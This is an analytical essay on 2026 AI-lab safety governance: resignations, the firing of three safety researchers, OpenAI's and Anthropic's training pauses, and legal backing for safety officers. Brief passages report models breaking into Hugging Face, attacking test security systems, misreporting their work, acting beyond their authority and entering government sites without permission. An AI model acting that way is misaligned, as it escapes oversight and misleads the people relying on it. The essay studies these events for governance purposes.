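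David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October after three and a half years at the company, and published his reasons in The Atlantic on October 3. He had led transparency work on its safety team, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. 爱范儿 (2026) reported in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* that he also led the drafting of the company's current safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of leading models.

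Robinson thought that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wanted AI companies to operate with the rigour of nuclear power plants. OpenAI releases models, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the models became more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

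Trial and error is a sensible way to deal with a flaw like GPT-4o's sycophancy, but a bad way to deal with a failure that nobody can reverse. Robinson blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule, and his opinion deserves weight because he had drafted the rules. But a rule can also protect a careful culture, as a minimum testing time would have.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni at about the time Robinson left. Nobody has reported a connection between the two events. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1, writing that the company accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

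Korbak and Balesni had both helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or release.

In its first statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On October 9 it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not say publicly what the information was.

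Forlini (2026) collected the researchers' differing accounts of their dismissals in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said she was told she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

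In their open letter of October 8, Korbak and colleagues denied leaking information for a press article about OpenAI's latest models becoming harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Wang said that the executive had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that the IT department had not removed her access when she asked. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

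Balesni's defence suggests that the two sides disagree more about whether he was allowed to share material than about whether he did. OpenAI said that the researchers broke clear policies. The researchers replied that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was writing the relevant policies as it went along. The messages and a dated copy of the policies would probably settle much of this disagreement.

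According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety research group Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave confidential OpenAI information to anyone outside the company. People use disappearing messages for privacy as well as to hide wrongdoing, so the setting proves little. It does make it harder for OpenAI to prove a leak and for the researchers to disprove one, because the messages may no longer exist.

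OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, and describing a leak in detail may repeat it. But the company could have described the type of information without revealing the contents, as Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, pointed out. 爱范儿 reported that he did not think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but he thought the company had said too little to show that such a damaging step was justified.

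The public evidence shows that OpenAI acted as investigator and judge in a dispute with people who had helped outsiders investigate the company. That evidence is not enough to tell whether OpenAI was right to dismiss them. The Safety and Security Committee could have asked an outside lawyer to read the evidence and publish a finding on each person.

Even a justified dismissal can frighten other staff if they can't tell what it was for. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and no longer knew what was allowed. They could not easily have measured this from outside, and they had an interest in saying it. But a researcher deciding whether to answer an evaluator's question will probably be more cautious after three colleagues have lost their jobs and one of them has blamed his dismissal on his contact with an evaluator.

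### Public attention and company policy

The cases attracted a lot of attention, but the changes in company policy were modest and are hard to attribute to the people who spoke out.

| Case | Public attention | What happened at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Exit contracts, May 2024 | Wide press coverage | OpenAI withdrew the clause and the threat to shares |
| Right-to-warn letter, June 2024 | Wide press coverage | OpenAI and Anthropic published assurances about raising concerns |
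| Sharma, February 2026 | Widely shared letter | Anthropic dropped its pause commitment 15 days later |
| Hitzig, February 2026 | Newspaper essay | OpenAI went ahead with its advertising test |
| Coxon, September 2026 | More than 100 million people reached overnight; a senator promised a bill | Nobody reported an immediate change at Anthropic |
| Robinson, October 2026 | Magazine essay | OpenAI said it keeps strengthening its safety practices |
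| Dismissals, October 2026 | Letter from 20 members of Congress | OpenAI admitted outside assessors in November, as it had promised before the dismissals |

After Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Sanders responded quickly to a few posts, but he only promised to introduce a bill, which is far from passing a law. Anthropic had said before Coxon resigned that it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, so Coxon's posts cannot have prompted that statement.

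The researchers dismissed in October got some of what they asked for. They wanted OpenAI to keep the commitment Altman made publicly on September 12 to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They feared the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. In November, OpenAI included METR among its embedded assessors. The letter may have made abandoning the plan more embarrassing, but OpenAI might have kept its promise without it.

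In a letter about the dismissals, dated October 29, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three dismissed employees had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. They set a deadline of November 13, but companies are not obliged to answer letters from individual members of Congress.

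The same letter describes two other OpenAI employees who objected without leaving. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, they told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time, according to the letter, which cites The New York Times. Constantin reported that in a replay of the break-in, the monitors OpenAI has since introduced flagged it more than 30 hours ahead.

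If this account is right, the employees identified the problem in time and used the proper channel, but the policy changed only after an accident. The account reached the public third-hand, and the executives may remember the conversation differently. But it is more informative about authority than most of the resignations, because it includes a specific request, a refusal, a reason for the refusal and a later event that showed who was right.

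Employees can also object together without threatening to leave. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. A petition like this probably protects each signer better than a lone complaint, because a chief executive would find it much harder to dismiss 394 people than three. But a petition can ask only for something that hundreds of people agree on, and it would be a slow way to object to one release.

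### Who speaks and who remains

Resignations give a distorted picture of what safety staff think. People who leave have more freedom and more reason to explain themselves than people who stay, and journalists are more interested in an employee who quits in alarm than in one who thinks the company is doing reasonably well. Some who stay are satisfied, but others may share the critics' fears and think they can do more good inside, as Hubinger apparently does.

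Money affects who can afford to speak and whether others trust them. After Robinson's essay, some readers wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. These readers suspected that people start objecting on principle once they are rich. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there vested, so this suspicion does not apply to his Anthropic shares, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. But he was also easier to dismiss as a newcomer. Trusting only critics who have given up their shares would exclude most of those who stayed long enough to know the company well.

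The reasons for leaving also differ. Hitzig objected to advertising, Robinson to haste and Coxon to the race as a whole, so a combined count of "safety resignations" doesn't measure how many people left over any one concern.

Departures also change who is left to object to risky decisions. Suppose a safety team has 20 members and eight of them would object to a risky launch. If six of the eight resign, the share of objectors falls from 40% to 14% (two of the remaining 14). The next launch will meet less resistance even if it is more dangerous, and the leader may take the lack of objections as a sign that safety has improved. Kokotajlo's estimate that OpenAI lost nearly half its staff working on long-term risks suggests that the effect could be large.

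A board could correct for some of this by asking the same questions of employees who leave and employees who stay. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could interview each departing safety employee and a random sample of those who stay, without managers present. It could ask whether they had raised an objection in the past year, what answer they got and whether they had kept an objection to themselves. If it published the totals each year, outsiders could compare the two groups.

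## Cases in which safety objections stopped or delayed a model

Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's executives reportedly put speed ahead of better monitoring. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI halted important training runs and abandoned a planned launch, and Anthropic postponed the training of its next model. These decisions are evidence against the view that safety staff always lose to the release schedule.

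### OpenAI's training pause of August 2026

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

It would be natural to assume that researchers rated a model's hacking ability critical and that the company then stopped training it. OpenAI's own posts give a different order:

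- Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. The two-week training pause also followed the break-in.
- On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model.
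- On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra.
- On September 1, it announced that Astra did meet the critical threshold.

An accident in which a model other than Astra broke into Hugging Face led to the two-week pause. The firm rating came four days after the largest run had restarted.

OpenAI acted on the uncertain rating of August 7 without waiting for a clearer result. It announced its doubts the day after reaching them and paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the Preparedness Framework required this slowdown, which may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks.

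OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had meant "great cost and delays" for its research, but gave no figures. In mid-August, many research jobs were still waiting to move to safer systems. The company was moving safety and alignment work first, a priority the Superalignment team had not had two years earlier.

OpenAI also slowed down while its main competitor did not. Days before the August 18 announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to carry on, according to Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public, so OpenAI had a lot to lose by falling behind.

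OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, at first only to a limited set of organisations, as Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. This was 27 days after OpenAI announced its doubts. It had not published an earlier release date, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay.

Astra behaved much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in at least one relevant test. OpenAI gave each model very hard hacking tasks and watched whether it attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did, according to OpenAI. The company credited several long-running research projects, so the delay can't explain the whole improvement.

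### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October 2026. On September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had canceled the launch because of concerns its researchers had raised during testing. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

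The model did worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Washington Post that the model was not reliable enough to release safely. She said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on reporting its work to users, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), which cites the newspaper. The Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence presumably also helped make the model useful, so OpenAI could not simply remove it.

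None of these reports identifies who made the decision, which under the Preparedness Framework belonged to the chief executive or a delegate. Jain explained the outcome publicly, but this doesn't mean she could have imposed it. The researchers' objection reached the people who decided, even though OpenAI had merged its safety and research organisations in July.

OpenAI also kept the promise it made after the sycophantic GPT-4o update to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. This time the testers didn't have to rely on impressions alone, because they could compare the new model's test results with those of a model already on sale.

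OpenAI said it would instead work on making future models safer, and that it expected them to be more capable too. In November, as Mowshowitz recorded, it released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, within about two months of shelving this one.

The delay probably hurt OpenAI less than it might seem, because the company had just released other models and was too short of computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted GPT-6 Astra. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna only the week before. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that earlier that month the company had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription because existing subscribers were using Astra so heavily.

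The objection also had a commercial side, because programmers who pay for an AI agent want to know whether it ran the tests it says it ran. Even a chief executive with no interest in safety might have hesitated to sell a model that was less truthful about this than its predecessor.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30, 2026, eleven days after it listed its shares. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to align the model better and to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

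Amodei wrote that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. It took all these steps voluntarily and continued smaller-scale research.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had already called for a slowdown in September, as Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His essay does not describe a safety officer overruling anyone, and Anthropic seems to have slowed down about as much as he wanted.

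His staff may have helped persuade him. In August, the company said it did not need to slow down. By early September, some of its senior leaders and many employees had signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development, according to an Anthropic post quoted by Fortune (2026). Nobody has said publicly whether the Responsible Scaling Officer or the Long-Term Benefit Trust asked for the November delay.

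Using a model, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that postponing the pretraining run would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or roughly 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wrote that this was probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic did not stop its other research. If the company kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

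These forecasts are very uncertain and measure only one benefit of a delay. If six weeks of security work stops someone from stealing a dangerous model, that is worth far more than three days. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because a delay can hurt a company commercially without much affecting when dangerous AI arrives.

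Outsiders also have to trust that Anthropic would have started a pretraining run in November if it had not paused. One reader commenting on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would need its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a trick. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could settle this by checking whether it had scheduled a run for November.

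### Four questions about each case

Leadership accepting an objection is little evidence of the objector's authority unless leadership had wanted to go ahead, so the first question in the table is whether it did. The other questions are who decided, what the company gave up, and whether it could have reversed the decision without outsiders noticing.

| Case | Did leadership want to proceed? | Who had the last word? | What did the delay cost? | Could the company have reversed it quietly? |
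|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause, August 2026 | It had planned the runs; any later resistance is not public | Not public | Two weeks of training and a longer hold on the largest run; cost in money not public | Yes, before the announcement |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Yes, before the test results; afterwards, not public | Chief executive or delegate under the framework; name not public | The October launch; lost revenue not public | No, because a launch is public |
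| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November 2026 | No sign of it | Not public | At least six weeks; cost in money not public | Yes, before the announcement |
| Anthropic's pause on general releases, November 2026 | No sign of it | Not public | Not public | No, because a general release is public |

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best test of the four, because OpenAI had planned to launch it within days or weeks. But Altman may no longer have wanted to launch it once he read the bad test results. The case would be much better evidence that Jain had real authority if she had needed a week of arguments to convince him.

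Announcing a training pause makes it harder to abandon. Few people outside OpenAI would have known if it had restarted its largest run before August 18, but after that date employees could compare the company's actions with its public statements. A release is harder to hide than a restarted training run, but a company can still release a similar model under a new name. To judge whether the objection to GPT-6.1 Astra lasted, outsiders would need both its scores and GPT-6.2 Astra's for honesty and staying within authority.

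### Stronger safety staff or more cautious leaders

These decisions can be read as a sign that internal authority has grown. In May 2024 OpenAI kept its launch date for GPT-4o despite employees' complaints about rushed tests, but in September 2026 it gave up a launch date because of test results. It had also slowed its training that August even though Anthropic would not, and competition is supposed to make such restraint less likely.

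OpenAI has also changed its procedures. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", which means employees can't use such a model until it passes an alignment test. Testers can therefore object long before the company has a launch date. The overview does not specify who can override a failed test, so the testers may have a veto, or leadership may be able to waive the requirement.

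On the other reading, the safety staff gained little power of their own, and leaders agreed with them because of accidents and outside pressure. The best evidence for this is that the request for monitoring was refused, and OpenAI introduced much broader monitoring only after the break-in.

That summer, the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during tests, including attempts to create fake online identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Beaumont reported that OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models in the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation.

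In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let the administration approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). By August the administration was working on a process for evaluating models before release. News that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra came a day before AI executives met President Trump. OpenAI was also about to sell shares to the public, so it had reason to fear lawsuits if it released a model that its own researchers had called unreliable.

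By then, OpenAI's leaders were saying that they wanted to slow down. By September 11, Altman had told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its competitors. In a policy statement that month, OpenAI quoted its chief scientist's call for "extreme caution" about the rapid rise of machine intelligence. Leaders who already want to slow down need much less persuading when a safety officer recommends a delay.

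Recent launches had reduced G, the gain from overruling an objection in the earlier inequality, and government attention had increased pL, the expected outside penalty. A leader could therefore accept an objection in September that they would have overruled in the spring, even if the safety staff had gained no authority.

The second reading explains more of the evidence, though not all of it. Suppose a leader under this much pressure would delay a troubling model 90% of the time if the safety staff had gained authority, and 70% of the time if they had not. If both possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, a delay would raise the chance that the staff had gained authority to only about 56%. In a calm year, the figures might be 50% and 10%, and a delay would raise the chance to about 83%.

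The dismissals also fit the second reading better. OpenAI accepted its researchers' objections to GPT-6.1 Astra, and three days later The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. OpenAI may have had good reasons for both decisions, but accepting the objections can't have reassured many employees that it was now safe to challenge leadership.

The two readings overlap, because safety staff ran the tests and explained the results that convinced leaders. This influence may have prevented some harm, but it amounts to authority only if it continues when leaders are less worried. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not "just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A much harder test would come if OpenAI's testers failed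 a model after a year without accidents, with a competitor ahead and the chief executive on record as wanting to launch.

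## Outside backing: what it gives officers in other fields and AI safety staff today

By autumn 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were worried enough about their own models to accept delays. A safety officer who has to object in a calmer year needs support that the chief executive cannot withdraw. Outside backing can give an officer five things:

- protection from dismissal for doing the job;
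- a direct line to the board or a regulator, so that a warning does not have to pass through the chief executive;
- a right to information, so that the officer does not depend on what executives choose to mention;
- a power to stop a decision;
- penalties for leaders who override the officer or break the rules that the officer watches over.

OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive in 2023, although they could not rely on what he told them. The staff who tested GPT-4o had the information but no power to delay the launch. Only the penalties correspond to pL, the expected outside penalty in the earlier inequality. Protection, access and information make it more likely that someone who understands the danger is there to object in the first place.

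If an officer has a veto but no job security, the company can replace them with someone who will never use it. Even an officer with a secure job needs information to know what to object to.

### Data protection officers and bank risk officers

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires public authorities and many companies that handle personal data on a large scale to appoint a data protection officer. The main protections are in Article 38, which the EU's Court of Justice quoted in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023). The employer may not tell the officer how to do the work, and may not dismiss or penalise the officer "for performing his tasks". The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. The employer must also consult the officer in good time on every issue that involves personal data, and provide the necessary resources and access.

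According to Thomas Helbing's legal commentary *Data Protection Officer (Articles 37-39 GDPR)*, the data protection officer monitors and advises but has no power to issue instructions, and so cannot block anything. A company can ignore the advice, but it risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover if it then breaks the GDPR's central rules. The officer is also the regulator's contact inside the company.

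An employer can still dismiss the officer for other reasons, though Germany requires a good reason for any dismissal. In X-FAB Dresden, the court accepted stricter national rules like this one, provided they do not keep an officer with a conflict of interest in the post. Such a conflict can arise if the officer's other duties include deciding why and how the company uses personal data. Anthropic's choice of Jared Kaplan as its Responsible Scaling Officer would probably fail a similar test, because he is also its chief science officer, a job that involves helping to decide which models the company builds.

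A bank's chief risk officer watches for risks that could make the bank fail, such as too many loans to one industry. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, must approve anyone before they take the post. Rules inherited from the EU give the head of risk direct access to the board and forbid the bank to remove that person without the board's approval. Since 2016, regulators have also been able to fine or ban senior managers, including chief executives, who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. A chief executive who ignores a risk warning may therefore face a personal penalty.

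Some banks let their risk officers veto large loans, but the law does not require it. Neither officer has a general legal power to stop a business decision. The law mainly makes it harder to remove them or withhold information from them.

### Whether stronger risk officers made banks safer

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, examined whether a risk officer's position mattered in the crisis of 2007 and 2008. They used a sample of 372 US banks, with details of the officer's position for a smaller group. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity during the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar signs of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly had no clear relation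 to performance or were associated with worse results.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) studied more than 70 large US bank holding companies. They scored each company's risk function on factors such as whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, and how active the board's risk committee was. They also compared the officer's pay with the chief executive's, a reasonable clue to real authority because companies tend to pay more to people they listen to. Companies with high scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and less tail risk, the danger of rare but very large losses. From 1995 to 2010, a high score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next.

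These results are encouraging, but a cautious bank may both appoint a strong risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. Suppose half of all banks are cautious and lose 20% of their value in a crisis, and the other half are reckless and lose 40%. If 80% of the cautious banks and 20% of the reckless ones have a risk officer who reports to the board, banks with such an officer lose 24% on average and the others lose 36%. The officers seem to save 12 percentage points, even though they have no effect in this example.

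Ellul and Yerramilli reduced one version of this problem by using the previous year's score, which the current year's losses could not have affected. But a new chief executive who disliked risk could still have both strengthened the risk function and cut back on lending. Both studies also measured what happened to banks, whose losses fall largely on their own shareholders. An AI company could do well for its shareholders while its model harmed other people.

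The case of the British bank HBOS shows how a company can remove a risk officer. Paul Moore, its head of group regulatory risk, told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had warned the bank about its sales culture and fast growth, and that its chief executive, James Crosby, had then dismissed him. HBOS said it had removed his post in a reorganisation. The accounting firm KPMG investigated for the bank and did not support his claim, and the regulator did not act to reverse the dismissal. In 2008 HBOS came close to collapse, and another bank, Lloyds TSB, took it over with the help of public money.

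Moore's warnings were mostly about how HBOS sold products to ordinary customers, but its largest losses came from lending to businesses, so the bank might have failed even if it had kept him. His case still shows a weakness in any rule against dismissing people for doing their jobs, because the employer will usually give another reason, and a reorganisation is hard to disprove. In 2013 the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that HBOS's risk function had low status, and that its leaders lacked experience in risk and expected to build their careers elsewhere in the bank.

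### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee since October 2025

Unlike a data protection officer or a bank's risk officer, the SSC can stop a model release. OpenAI created the committee voluntarily, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote its main powers into their conditions for allowing the company to restructure. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had opposed the company's original plan, counted 20 concessions and called the result a substantial improvement on that plan.

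The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). It therefore does not have to prove that a model deserves a "high" risk rating before halting its release. Under these terms, it could have held back GPT-4o solely because the testers had only a week.

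When directors of OpenAI's business decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In 2023 lawyers disagreed about whether OpenAI's directors could put humanity first. Now a director who stops a profitable model for safety reasons is doing what the company's charter requires, and has less to fear from an investor's lawsuit.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) turns these promises into a signed agreement. OpenAI cannot end it without the attorney general's written consent, and a court in San Francisco settles disputes. The business must also sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over its actions on safety and security, and send the attorney general a copy.

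The same agreement requires the business to supply the nonprofit, free of charge, with the staff, technology and other help it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The Superalignment team had no such rule to support its requests for compute.

The committee's greatest weakness is probably its access to information. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can attend every meeting of the company's board and must receive everything the board regularly gets, plus anything else it is given about AI safety. But this only guarantees that he knows as much as the company's directors, and in 2023 executives did not always tell the directors about launches and reviews. The agreement gives Kolter no right to get the testers' results directly, though the unpublished contract may.

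Kolter also has no protection from removal. The agreement names him as the first chair but has no rule about who can remove him or why. The chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, which rules out Altman. But directors who sit on both boards make up a large majority of the nonprofit's board and could choose a more agreeable chair without breaking the agreement.

The committee also has no regular meetings with the attorney general. Another committee of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and senior managers of the business must be available every quarter. The attorney general can hire experts at OpenAI's expense, but only to review major transactions such as a change of control, not the safety of a model.

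OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Under the agreement, the power to halt releases will continue, so OpenAI probably could not remove it just by giving notice. But the notice clause suggests that the nonprofit could change other parts of the committee's authority without the attorney general's consent.

### How the committee has used its powers

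Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter gave some evidence to the contrary when he testified in Musk v. Altman in May 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported from the transcript that he said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review.

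This is the clearest known use of a safety body's power over releases at OpenAI, but Kolter said nobody had pushed back. Leadership may have agreed with the committee, or may have given way because it knew the committee could insist. The published testimony does not identify the models or the dates. The committee could already delay releases before October 2025, so the delays may have been unrelated to the attorneys general.

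If a model has to wait for the SSC's final review, an unanswered request for data is enough to postpone the launch. Neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the testers of GPT-4o could delay a launch this way.

The Hugging Face break-in tested a part of the committee's job that is less about releases. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on June 27, 2026 but advised that stopping it "was not required". After one of the company's servers crashed, they repaired it and resumed the tests on July 7. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew any of this at the time. The committee later oversaw OpenAI's investigation, and California's attorney general opened his own, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

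The power to halt a release did not help here, but the committee also has authority over how OpenAI develops models. It could order better monitoring if it knew the monitoring was poor.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help oversee the business, although it had hired people to give out grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to deny the nonprofit's role in oversight. Still, a few part-time directors cannot examine dozens of test results by themselves. They should ask for more help, and the agreement gives them a strong claim to it.

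### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, according to the unofficial copy of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by an AI system that nobody is supervising.

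The law thus makes a company's own promises binding. A safety officer told to skip a step in the published framework can answer that skipping it would be illegal, which is a much better argument than saying it would be unwise. But the company writes the framework. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies.

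Johnston was speaking to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, after his group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits it to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project said OpenAI had published no tiers for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project said that framework does not cover loss of control.

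The accusation is specific enough for anyone to check, whereas nobody could have checked one about the 20% compute pledge. But the law lets only California's attorney general seek a penalty for a broken framework.

The penalty is also small. A violation can cost a company up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of $500 million, the lowest revenue at which the strict duties apply. If a chief executive thought there was an even chance of the maximum penalty, overruling a safety officer would add $500,000 to the expected loss, less than almost any launch of a leading model is worth. The fine alone would change few decisions, though bad publicity and the prospect of several violations would add to the expected loss.

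A company can also change a rule it would otherwise break. It then has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so staff and the public may learn of the change only afterwards. The law gives nobody the power to stop a release and does not require companies to have a safety officer. *OpenAI Report Card* records that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wrote to California's governor to ask for stronger rules, including independent audits and controls for shutting models down.

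SB 53 does more for individual employees. A company may not punish staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information but does not have to be right.

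If a tester warns the attorney general about a model and the company abolishes her job in a reorganisation a month later, she has to show in court that her warning was probably one of the causes. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. This addresses the difficulty in Moore's case. She can also ask the court to suspend the dismissal while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether the dismissal would make other employees afraid to speak up.

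Large companies must also give these employees an anonymous way to report a danger. They must tell whoever made the report each month what they have done about it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Companies do not have to share a report with a director accused in it. OpenAI's directors would have found such a channel useful in 2023, because it gives directors information that the chief executive has not selected.

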